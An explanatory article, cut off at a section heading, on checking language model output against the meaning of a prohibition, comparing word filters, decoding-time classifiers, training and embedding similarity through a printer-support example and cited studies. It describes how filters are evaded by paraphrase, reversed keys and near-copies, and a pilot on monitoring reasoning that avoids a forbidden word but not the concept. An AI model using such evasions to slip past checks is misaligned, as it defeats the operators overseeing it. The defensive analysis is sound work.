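# Checking generated text against the meaning of a prohibition

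## Prohibitions, text generation and the places a check can sit

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that put such models in front of customers usually attach rules to them. Many of these rules are prohibitions, which state in ordinary language what an output must not say or convey. A semantic constraint encoder is a proposed component for enforcing prohibitions. It would represent what a prohibition means, so that software could compare the model's output with that meaning during generation and catch a violation even if it is reworded. No established system goes by this name, though most of the parts it would need exist under other names.

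### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, the software picks a word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" has 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special marker that ends the response. The text so far is called the prefix, and the procedure for turning probabilities into text is called decoding.

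The model works on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. In English most tokens are whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Anyone who wants to ban a word therefore has to work out which sequences of tokens spell it.

Ordinary decoding never revises a token once it has been chosen. Every later token depends on that token, and if the service streams its answer, the customer has already read it. But each step also produces a list of possible next tokens with their probabilities, and any intervention during decoding depends on software outside the model being able to alter that list before the next token is drawn.

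The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 768 or 1,024) that represents the token's meaning. Training gives tokens with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. In one of the textbook's illustrations, "sweet" is near "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried". Whole sentences can have embeddings too, which is why embeddings attract people who want to compare an answer with a rule.

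An encoder is a network that turns tokens into embeddings without generating any text. In an earlier draft of the book, Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers usually train encoders to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, then often turn them into classifiers, programs that assign a label to a text. Models that write text use only the words that came before. This difference matters here because the rest of an unfinished answer hasn't been written yet.

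### One rule and five outputs

Suppose a printer maker runs a support assistant and gives it this rule: "Do not tell customers that the Model K printer will be discontinued." The table below lists five things the assistant might write and whether each complies under three guesses about what the rule's author wanted. Under the literal reading, the assistant must not state the fact in any words. Under the secrecy reading, customers must not find out before the official announcement. Under the no-commitments reading, only sales staff may make statements about the product's future that a customer could rely on.

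| Output | Literal | Secrecy | No commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement: "The Model K printer will be discontinued." | violation | violation | violation |
| Paraphrase: "Production of the Model K ends in June." | violation | violation | violation |
| Hint: "Model K owners may want to stock up on spare parts." | allowed | violation | allowed |
| Denial: "The Model K will not be discontinued." | allowed | allowed | violation |
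| Mention: "I can't discuss whether the Model K will be discontinued." | allowed | doubtful | allowed |

The direct statement and the paraphrase break the rule on any reading. The paraphrase motivates the proposal because it conveys what the rule forbids without using the words the rule names. Whether anything below it in the table breaks the rule depends on what the rule's author meant. The mention is doubtful under the secrecy reading because a refusal can reveal the secret, especially if the same assistant readily confirms that the Model J is staying. The secrecy reading also has the ugly consequence of permitting a false denial, which keeps the secret better than anything else in the table.

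Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models discusses a similar rule, in which an airline tells its assistant not to discuss current weather conditions, even if asked. According to the constitution, a new employee given that instruction would probably take it as a way to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about flight delays, and would tell the customer that the subject is off limits. A check that blocked the mention would block this reply, even though Anthropic wants Claude to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, including when it cannot say why. The constitution leaves less room for the denial. It lets Claude withhold information for an operator's business reasons, but says Claude should basically never lie, and it counts "misleading implicature" as a form of deception. These norms apply only to Anthropic's own models. A printer maker using another supplier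 would still have to decide how to treat these cases, but could decide differently.

It would have to do so before building anything, because the check needs example outputs labelled as violations or not, both for training and for testing. If one labeller goes by the aim of secrecy and another by the literal wording, the hint gets both labels, and the finished check approximates a rule that nobody wrote. Making the check match those labels more accurately would not fix this. One could instead rewrite the rule: "Do not state, imply or deny that the Model K will be discontinued. Saying that the subject is closed is allowed." This is clumsier than the original, but two people could apply it to the five outputs and agree.

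### Three places to enforce the rule

The simplest enforcement is a token filter, which blocks listed tokens, words or string patterns regardless of what the surrounding text means. A filter can act during decoding. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the general mechanism, in which a checker marks every token in the vocabulary with a 1 or a 0 before the model samples each token. A 0 means that no possible continuation after that token could satisfy the constraint, so decoding discards it. A filter can also scan text. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the filter in Amazon's Bedrock service looks for exact matches in users' prompts and the model's responses. AWS suggests competitor and product names as possible entries. Adding a word to a list requires no training.

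If "discontinued" is added to the list, the filter blocks the direct statement, but it also blocks the denial and the mention, which contain the same word, and lets through the paraphrase and the hint. Judged by the repaired rule, it blocks the one acceptable answer and misses two violations. Banning "Model K" instead would leave the assistant unable to help anyone who owns one. Longer lists help a little, but *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that translation models produced banned words with different endings. The more basic problem is that the same word can serve opposite purposes. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024) gives the pair "I can help with a murder" and "I do not support murder", and concludes that a program cannot verify such constraints by rule. Its experiments use a trained scoring model instead.

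A check on meaning during decoding estimates from the prefix whether the text is heading for a violation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. For each likely next token, it sketches a possible continuation, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, and multiplies the token's original probability by that chance. In the printer example, with invented numbers, suppose the prefix is "The Model K printer will be" and the candidates are "available" at 0.5, "discontinued" at 0.3 and "phased" at 0.2. If the estimated chances of ending in an acceptable answer are 0.9, 0.02 and 0.05, the products are 0.45, 0.006 and 0.01. Rescaling these to add up to one gives "available" a probability of about 0.97. The method lowers the probability of both "discontinued" and "phased" without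 a list of banned words.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters, using 400 prompts and ten continuations of each. Their measure of the probability of a toxic output fell from 37.25% under plain sampling to 0.25% with the check. They used the same classifier to steer the text and to grade it, so the result is good evidence that decoding can be made to follow a classifier, but weaker evidence that the classifier recognises toxicity.

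Their classifiers also each cover a fixed attribute, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. The printer rule would need its own classifier, and so would any rule added next month. Other work on "semantic" decoding accepts richer constraints, but in formal notation. *AGDecode* (2026) uses the term to mean checking whether a prefix can still become a program with some required property, and *SEM-CTRL* expresses its constraints in a logic-based grammar. People are unlikely to write a grammar for a rule against giving away a product plan.

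Bedrock comes closer on this point. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* explains that a customer can define a forbidden topic in up to 200 characters of plain language. The service then checks prompts and responses against that definition and returns a fixed message when it detects a match. This is a working check on meaning, and customers can add rules without a new training run, but each rule must be a topic. AWS tells users not to write definitions as instructions or include exceptions, so the repaired printer rule would have to shrink to something like "statements or questions about the end of production of the Model K". That topic plainly covers the direct statement, the denial and the mention, but also a customer's innocent question. A semantic constraint encoder, as proposed, would accept written rules as freely as Bedrock accepts topics, keep the distinctions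 the topic format drops, and act inside the decoding loop as Ahmed and colleagues' method does.

The remaining place for a check is training, where developers change the model itself so that it seldom produces the forbidden output. In the stage that Jurafsky and Martin call preference alignment, the training data pairs a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. For the printer, the mention might be the chosen response and the paraphrase the rejected one. The training signal can reflect the meaning of a complete answer, which no filter does, but it has to cover the prohibition. *RLVP* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for completing its task broke side rules in nearly every episode. Adding a separate penalty for violations brought the violation rate close to zero while task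 success stayed high. Developers can also count an answer as correct only if it does the task and keeps every rule.

All of this happens before customers use the model, so a new prohibition means more training. Operators usually avoid that by writing the rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages. This relies on the model's general training in following instructions, adds no separate check, and is unreliable. In tests reported in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), one model told to avoid a word still used it in 5% to 44% of samples, depending on how strongly the question called for that word.

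| Place | What it works on | When it acts | New rule at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token filter | Tokens or strings | Before each token, or on finished text | Yes, as new list entries |
| Check on meaning during decoding | The prefix and its likely continuations | While the model writes | Only if the check can take the rule as text; a classifier for one attribute cannot |
| Training | Example outputs with rewards or preferences | Before deployment | No, except as an instruction the model may not follow |

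### What the component would have to do

The proposal bundles together four jobs, and a design can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The check has to represent the rule. It could use a point or a region among embeddings, or the unchanged text of the rule, given to a model that judges outputs against it. Either representation must preserve small words, because the direct statement and the denial differ by little more than a "not", and the repaired rule depends on an exception.

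The check has to give each text a violation score, a number estimating how likely the text is to break the prohibition. Under the repaired rule, the paraphrase should score about as high as the direct statement, and the mention should score low even though it shares most of the direct statement's words.

The component has to handle unfinished text, and methods built for formal languages help less with this than they seem to. *ChopChop* (2025) defines a monitor as a function that returns yes or no depending on whether some completion of the prefix would satisfy the constraint. This is a demanding test for computer code, because one wrong symbol can make every completion invalid. In ordinary language, almost any prefix can still be completed in a way that satisfies the constraint, so this type of monitor would return yes nearly every time. For example, "Production of the Model K ends in June"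 might continue "is a sentence I am not able to confirm", which is odd but arguably within the rule. The component needs to estimate how the text will probably continue, and to do so early, since "The Model K printer will be" breaks no rule but may be one token away from breaking one.

Finally, the check has to trigger an action when the score passes a threshold. It might remove the offending tokens from the next draw, return to an earlier point in the text and try again, or replace the answer with a fixed message. A low threshold causes over-blocking, where the system stops or changes outputs that break no rule, while a high one lets violations through. The timing of the action can also leak information. If the assistant shows its answer word by word and the check cuts it off after "The Model K printer will be", the customer can probably guess how the sentence was going to end.

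## What instructions and word filters miss

A printer maker considering building such a component should first check whether it needs one. For some prohibitions, it is enough to write a rule into the system prompt, which takes almost no effort, or to add a word to a filter, which takes a minute.

### An instruction on its own

Rana tested a very simple prohibition on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer and had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana added an instruction not to use that word and drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

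The failures followed a quantity that Rana calls semantic pressure, written P0. It is the probability that the model's answer would begin with the forbidden word if the prompt did not forbid it. Rana adds up the probabilities of the word's variants (lower case, capitals, with and without a leading space) and counts a variant only if the word ends there, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not. A curve fitted to the samples relates pressure to failure:

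probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P0))

This comes to about 5% when P0 is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. The measured rates given earlier were 5% at pressures below 0.2 and 44% at pressures of 0.8 and above, so the curve fits well at both ends. Individual prompts scatter widely around the curve, so it is more useful for estimating how often a type of question will cause trouble than for predicting any one answer.

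An instruction that names a forbidden word can make the model more likely to use it. When the model always took its most probable token, it used the forbidden word on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of those failures and in 13% of the successes, so this priming accounts for a minority of failures. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability noticeably but not enough to prevent the word, and in the rest it made little difference.

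The corrected version of the paper, for which Rana fixed several measurement errors and reran every experiment, adds the comparison with successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

Rana suggests forbidding a category instead of a word, but doesn't test the idea. For example, a printer maker could try "Do not discuss the future availability of any product", which at least keeps the word "discontinued" out of the prompt.

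These results come from one small model, asked questions to which the forbidden word was the right answer. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The models wrote short texts under one to twelve rules at once, drawn from 36 types, and a program checked each rule. They obeyed "do not use this word" 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time across the whole benchmark. Better models probably explain part of the difference from Rana's results. The task must explain some of it too, since it is much easier to avoid a word in a short essay than in a one-word answer.

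Adding rules causes more trouble than the word ban does. Under eight rules, the models kept each one about 41% of the time on average and kept all eight 5.7% of the time. Even GPT-5.5, which did best, kept every rule less than half the time once there were seven. Many of these rules are harder than anything in a support assistant's prompt (one asks for sentences in alphabetical order), so the printer maker need not expect figures this bad. But Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, and with independent failures, ten rules that are each kept 98% of the time are all kept only 82% of the time. Telling the models to plan first did not help. Letting them revise their answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle one or two more rules.

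Neither study reports how often a model told to keep quiet about the Model K would reveal the news in other words. Rana counts an answer as compliant if the forbidden word is absent, whatever else the answer conveys. Vasileva left out rules about meaning because a fixed program cannot check them. The nearest evidence is about copying: in *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) told an eight-billion-parameter model not to reproduce passages from its training data, and the instruction alone reduced copying only slightly.

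### How a word filter works during decoding

To choose each token, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Banning a token means replacing its logit with minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. The probabilities of the remaining tokens then rise by the same factor so that they still add up to one, as the formula in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows.

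Filtering is harder when a word is made of several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to suppress phrases that models overuse, gives the example of "catatonic", which might consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". A filter that bans the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method lowered a model's writing score from about 68 out of 100 to 28, and the text filled with repetition and misspellings.

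A more careful filter penalises only the token that would complete a banned sequence. One version, in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, arranges the banned sequences in a tree in which each branch is a token that continues some banned entry. The software tracks its place in the tree as the text grows, which makes it a finite automaton, a device that holds a current state and updates it with each new symbol. Long lists become practical because the software does not have to compare the text with every entry at every step. The drawback is that the model has already written most of the banned word when the filter acts. If it has written "discontin" and the filter blocks "ued", the most likely continuations are "uing" and "uation", which produce other forms of the same word.

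Stemming catches different forms of a word by stripping their endings, so that "discontinued", "discontinuing" and "discontinuation" all reduce to "discontinu". But stems can also match unrelated words. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026), language models played the word game Taboo in Italian. One filter banned every token that began with the stem of a forbidden word or was itself the beginning of one. When a card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", the filter blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words.

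Backtracking avoids most of this damage. The software lets the model write freely and checks each word once it is complete. If the word's stem is on the list, the software returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model continue from there. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that does the same for phrases and for patterns with gaps, such as "It's not X, it's Y". It removed all banned patterns, even with 8,000 on the list, and another language model judged that there was no loss of quality. But the sampler produced 69% fewer tokens per second with 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000, figures that Paech and colleagues describe as a worst case.

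The sampler also offers a soft ban, which makes a word less likely without forbidding it. In one example, a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The soft ban cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "Mural", so the model is still likely to choose it. This is sensible for matters of style but would be a serious flaw in a prohibition, because the ban is weakest when the context most strongly calls for the banned content, for instance when a customer asks directly whether the Model K is being discontinued.

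### Where the probability goes

A hard ban does keep the string out. The question is what the model writes in its place.

In the same invented example, the prefix "The Model K printer will be" is followed by "available" with probability 0.5, "discontinued" with 0.3 and "phased" with 0.2. Banning "discontinued" leaves a total of 0.7, and dividing by that total gives "available" 0.71 and "phased" 0.29. The filter therefore reduces the chance of revealing the news from 0.5 to 0.29, even though it makes "phased" more likely.

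If the system prompt includes an internal notice about the end of production and the customer asks about it directly, the model strongly tends to disclose it.

| Next token | Before the ban | "discontinued" banned | "phased" banned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| discontinued | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| phased | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| retired | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| available | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The first ban removes the wording that the model would have used four times out of five, but the chance of disclosure falls only from 0.97 to 0.85. The second ban lowers it to 0.63. In general, if L is the combined probability of all the tokens that lead to disclosure and b is the part of L that the list covers, the chance of disclosure after the ban is (L − b) / (1 − b). When L is close to 1, this chance stays high until the list covers nearly every way of disclosing the information.

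*Attention Meets Reachability* describes a related limitation of masks in general. Blocking tokens one step at a time guarantees that a finished text obeys the formal rule, but it usually gives a different mix of texts from sampling whole answers and discarding those that break the rule. A mask accounts for whether a token is permitted now, but not for how likely that token is to lead to an acceptable answer. Ahmed and colleagues' method adds this information.

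Researchers in machine translation have for years banned words to make models use synonyms instead. Kajiwara (2019), in *Negative lexically constrained decoding for paraphrase generation*, identifies the words in a sentence that need rewriting and bans them, which forces the model to find other wording. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* gives the example "He dodged the ball", where a ban on "dodge" should produce something like "He avoided the ball". Such bans produce paraphrases, which a prohibition on meaning has to catch.

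The same translation study also measured how often banned words reappeared in a different form. It trained an English-to-Czech model to read a list of banned words along with each sentence. The translations avoided 91% of the exact forms on the list, but when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form, 34% of the banned words were still there, most of them with a different ending. One got through because an opening quotation mark changed how the tokenizer split it, and another because the model used an alternative spelling. Training the model on stems narrowed the gap between the two counts from 25 percentage points to 17, but the share of banned words still present by dictionary form rose to 39%, and the translations got slightly worse.

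### Filters against copying

Developers trying to stop a model from reciting whole passages of copyrighted or private text have met the same difficulty. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that perfectly prevents exact copying from the training data. They could still extract memorised text by slightly changing the style of the prompt, and sometimes with the original prompt unchanged.

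*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses this filter, known as MemFree, as a baseline and explains how it works. The filter rejects any token that would complete a run of n tokens found in a protected text, with n set between 3 and 10. If n is 10, a near-copy of a 100-token passage can pass with every tenth token changed and the other 90 intact. The filter can produce such a near-copy itself. When it blocks the tenth token, decoding takes the next best one, and the model may then continue the passage from where it left off. Setting n to 3 would catch far more, but it would also block ordinary three-token phrases that occur in the protected text.

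A model can be more likely to produce a near-copy of a text than an exact copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) lists a model's most probable continuations of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The first, with a probability of 0.148, lacks only the final full stop. The exact text comes second, at 0.143. Counting only exact copies would miss more than half of the combined extraction risk from these two continuations.

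Work since Ippolito and colleagues has not fixed the weaknesses of exact matching. *SCOPE* (2025) also uses MemFree as a baseline and notes that paraphrases or small edits may get past it. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) presents a newer method for detecting and removing quotations. It describes removing them as necessary but not sufficient, because non-literal copying remains an open problem.

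### The Taboo experiment

In the game Taboo, a player has to describe a target word so that others can guess it, without using the forbidden words on the card. These bans are unusually hard to follow because the forbidden words are the ones that come to mind first. Candussio and colleagues transcribed 194 Italian cards from the physical game and gave them to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each description could be at most 30 words.

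They compared several ways of enforcing the ban. The prompt could list the forbidden words and rule out any word with the same root. The stem filter could block tokens in advance, or the software could backtrack whenever a forbidden word appeared. The last method, tried only on Gemma, changed the model's internal state using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks the state into thousands of features, each ideally tied to one concept. For each forbidden word, they ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and noted which feature responded most. While the model wrote, they pushed its internal state away from the average direction of those features. With this method, the prompt did not include the forbidden words.

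The table gives the share of descriptions that avoided the forbidden words, words related to them, and the target word. The last column measures how guessable Gemma's descriptions were by how often the target's first token was among Gemma's own ten most likely guesses.

| Enforcement | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | Gemma's descriptions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
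| None | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% | 11.3% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% | 17.5% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% | 17.0% |
| Steering | 55.7% | – | – | 21.1% |

The paper reports 55.7% for steering in its main results and 56.7% in a later passage, both far below the figure for a plain instruction. Steering also made the model drift out of Italian in 45% of the descriptions shown to human guessers, and a description that slips into English can avoid the words on an Italian list without withholding any information.

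Both decoding filters kept out almost every forbidden word. Most of the remaining failures came from the model using the target word itself, which the prompt had not told it to avoid. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, this happened in 4.1% of descriptions with no ban, 7.7% with tokens blocked in advance and 12.4% with backtracking. This is consistent with probability shifting from the forbidden words to the nearest word still available, which on a Taboo card is the target word.

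Eight people also tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions. They succeeded 38% of the time when a decoding filter enforced the ban, 31% with steering and 23% when the ban was only in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a filter pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, whereas a model that is only told to avoid certain words produces cautious, vague descriptions.

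A correct guess is the goal in Taboo, but it would be a leak for a company with a secret. Near-perfect compliance with the word list is therefore no evidence that the model withheld the meaning. Here, the method that enforced the list during decoding produced the descriptions that people guessed most often. The 38% should not be used as a leak rate for other settings, because the models' task was to convey the meaning, the group of guessers was small, and some descriptions were bad (one defined semolina as a hard, round bump on the skin). People guessed between 85% and 95% of the targets from human-written descriptions, so a better writer than these models would presumably convey much more under the same ban.

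### The printer outputs under a ban on "discontinu-"

If the printer maker scanned finished answers for the stem "discontinu-", it would stop the same three of the five outputs as it does with the full word "discontinued". If it banned the stem during decoding instead, the model would continue with other wording. The replacements below are invented, but each avoids the stem in the obvious way. The last column applies the repaired rule, which forbids the hint and the denial but allows the mention.

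| Output | Matches the stem? | What the model might write | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Yes | "The Model K printer will be phased out." | Violation before and after |
| Paraphrase | No | Unchanged | Violation |
| Hint | No | Unchanged | Violation |
| Denial | Yes | "The Model K will not be phased out." | Violation before and after |
| Mention | Yes | "I can't discuss whether the Model K will be phased out." | Allowed before and after |

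The filter rewords three outputs but doesn't change the verdict on any of them. Its log would still look reassuring, because it would show many interventions and no uses of the banned word. The stem also matches "discontinuous", so the assistant could no longer tell a customer what causes a discontinuous line down the page.

### When a word filter is enough

A quick way to decide whether a prohibition needs a check on meaning is to reword a typical violation without any of the listed strings and ask whether it would still do the same harm. "Production ends in June" would do as much harm as the original, so the printer rule needs such a check, though many other prohibitions do not.

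Word filters are best suited to passwords and access keys, because only the exact characters will open the account. The operator knows the string in advance, and it hardly ever occurs by accident, so the filter will seldom block harmless text. It mainly misses disguised copies, such as one with a hyphen between every two characters. Removing spaces and punctuation before the comparison catches the simplest disguises, but a determined user can still ask for the key backwards.

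With slurs, the word itself does most of the harm. An insult that avoids the slur may still be an insult, but a different rule would cover it. The weakness of a word list here is over-blocking, because it cannot distinguish abuse from a customer's complaint that quotes it. A company may reasonably decide that its support assistant never needs to repeat the slur in either case, though a service that moderates reports of abuse could not.

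Pattern matching catches some personal identifiers more reliably than others. *CAMP* (2026), a paper on protecting privacy in long conversations, finds it still effective for well-formatted items such as social security and phone numbers, but weak on details that identify someone only in context. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) reports many false positives and poor results on text without a fixed format. These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish filters for a known value from filters for a known format. A filter for one customer's phone number will rarely be wrong, but a filter for anything that looks like a phone number will also catch a printer company's many order and serial numbers.

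Pattern matching is not enough to enforce a rule that nobody should be able to work out who a customer is. "The head teacher at the only school in the village" contains no identifier but may describe exactly one person. The clues can also be spread across several messages. According to *CAMP*, the widely used masking tool Presidio processes each message separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it cannot connect a job mentioned in one message with a village mentioned in another.

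## Representing a prohibition as a vector or a region

If a word list cannot enforce a rule, the check on meaning that takes the least computation is to embed the rule and each generated sentence, then measure how close the two embeddings are. The software embeds the rule only once. Each sentence then takes one pass through a small encoder, plus a few hundred multiplications per rule, so enforcing a hundred rules takes barely more computation than enforcing one.

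### Comparing two embeddings

Picture each embedding as an arrow from a common starting point. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(r, s) = (r · s) / (|r| × |s|)

Here r is the rule's embedding and s is the sentence's. The top is the sum of each number in r times the matching number in s, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For r = (3, 4) and s = (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

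For this to measure meaning, the encoder has to place paraphrases close together, and developers usually achieve that with contrastive training. They give the encoder an anchor sentence a, a "positive" p that should lie near it and some "negatives" n that should not. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

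loss = −log [ e^cos(a,p) / (e^cos(a,p) + sum of e^cos(a,n) over the negatives) ]

The loss falls as the positive moves towards the anchor and the negatives move away. The result depends heavily on which negatives the developers choose. Suppose the anchor is "The Model K printer will be discontinued", the positive is a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.80 to the anchor, and the only negative is an unrelated sentence with a similarity of 0.20. The loss is 0.44. Adding the anchor's denial as a second negative, with a similarity of 0.95, raises the loss to 1.00, and training now pushes the denial strongly away from the anchor. But the standard method draws its negatives at random from the other training pairs, which rarely include a denial of the anchor, so the loss rarely penalizes the encoder for placing the two close together.

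Now suppose the printer maker embeds the forbidden statement and reads its rule literally, so that a denial is allowed. With invented scores, the check might see this:

| Sentence | Similarity to the forbidden statement | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| "The Model K will not be discontinued." | 0.95 | allowed |
| "Production of the Model K ends in June." | 0.80 | violation |
| "Hold the power button for five seconds." | 0.20 | allowed |

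The denial scores higher than the paraphrase, so any threshold that catches the paraphrase also blocks the denial. A threshold of 0.90 blocks the denial but lets the paraphrase through, and a threshold of 0.50 blocks both. Under the repaired rule the denial is also a violation, but the mention is allowed and raises the same problem because it repeats most of the forbidden statement. The assistant might also be unable to reassure a customer that the Model J will not be discontinued.

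Real encoders can give a contradiction of a sentence a higher similarity score than a paraphrase. Truong and colleagues compared sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a strong general-purpose encoder. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a longer example about grants for Fulbright scholars, in which a light rewording scored 0.96 and a negated version scored 0.98.

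### Why a denial scores so high

Encoders learn what words mean from the contexts in which they occur, and people assert and deny things in much the same contexts. Similarity between embeddings therefore mostly reflects topic. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measures this for models that match audio clips to descriptions. In one of the two model families it covers, changing whether a description affirmed or denied a sound had only 12% of the effect on the embedding that changing the sound had.

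Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, adds a cause: writers reverse a sentence by inserting or swapping a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. About 72% of all the tokens in a sentence and its natural reversal occurred in both, compared with 6% for a sentence and a full restatement. A score that follows wording will therefore tend to rate a reversal as closer to the original than a restatement is.

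Frias also tested a guard from working software that was meant to flag a rewritten instruction if its meaning had changed, using a similarity score below 0.60 as the trigger. None of the 56 meaning-changing edits scored below 0.83, so the guard missed them all, including a change from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" that scored 0.96. It did worst on weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, both of which matter in a rule. A prohibition check flags high similarity instead of low, so the same insensitivity would make it block too much.

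The embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same amount of wording with the original, the best two of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The test used only ten pairs of each kind and one annotator. A printer maker also cannot control how much wording a text shares with the rule, and the paraphrases it most needs to catch share few words with it, particularly if a word filter has already steered the model away from the obvious wording.

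The remaining problem, which a better encoder would not fix, is that cosine similarity has no direction. Swapping r and s in the formula does not change the score. Violation is closer to entailment, which does have a direction. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "We are ending the whole K range" entails "The Model K is ending", so it breaks a rule that protects the news about the Model K. If the rule instead protected the news about the whole range, "The Model K is ending" would not reveal it. Both cases compare the same two sentences and get the same score, though only the first is a violation. Entailment does not cover every violation either, since the hint about spare parts entails nothing about production but still reveals the secret.

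### The distance-to-forbidden-concept pilot

The blog post *COT control* describes a 2026 pilot that applied a cosine check to text that did not contain the forbidden word. The pilot used 150 questions from a test of whether models can control their written reasoning. Each question had a forbidden word central to it, such as "moles" for a chemistry problem. Two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS-120B, answered the questions under three conditions: no mention of the word, an instruction to avoid it, and an instruction to use it repeatedly.

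The author split the reasoning into sentences and embedded each with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The author also embedded a stock sentence, "This is a concept of" followed by the forbidden word. The "distance to forbidden concept" was one minus the cosine similarity between a reasoning sentence's embedding and the stock sentence's. To keep the word itself from determining the result, the author first replaced it and its close synonyms in the reasoning with a placeholder.

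When told to avoid the word, Nemotron still used it or a synonym in every trace (a written-out piece of reasoning). GPT-OSS avoided both in 14 of its 150 traces. A word filter would pass those 14, but their closest points were about 0.78 from the forbidden concept, compared with about 0.65 for traces that contained the word. Sentences with no sign of the word or its synonyms were usually 0.89 to 0.90 away. The author concluded that the models had dropped the word while still reasoning about the concept, and that a check on meaning would catch what a word filter misses.

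Yueh Han Chen, first author of the paper that supplied the questions, objected in the comments that any correct reasoning would lie near a word so central to the question, because it would be on topic. The author had found that the choice of question explained about 90% of the variation in average distance and the instruction less than 0.5%, which Chen thought was consistent with either explanation. Chen suggested measuring the distance to irrelevant words, and the author replied that such a control had shown no dip, with average distances around 0.8 to 0.9. The author also argued that the two explanations need not be separated, because the question itself introduces the concept and a monitor would catch it either way.

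That reply is somewhat persuasive for a monitor that only needs to detect what a model is reasoning about. It doesn't help the printer maker. When a customer asks about the future of the Model K, every proper answer, including a refusal, is on topic, so a check that blocks the topic blocks them all.

Comparing 0.78 with 0.89 to 0.90 also overstates the dip, because 0.78 is the lowest distance in a whole trace, while 0.89 to 0.90 is typical of single sentences. The lowest of many varying distances will fall below their average even if nothing unusual happened. The average distance in the 14 traces without the forbidden word was about 0.90, the same as for sentences with no sign of the concept. A fairer test would compare the lowest distance to the forbidden word with the lowest distance to an irrelevant word in the same traces.

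All of these similarities are also low. A distance of 0.65 is a cosine similarity of 0.35, far below the 0.78 that MPNet gave the restated claim about global warming. A threshold tuned for one encoder and one phrasing of the rule will not carry over to another, and the author had not yet varied either.

### Training encoders to notice negation

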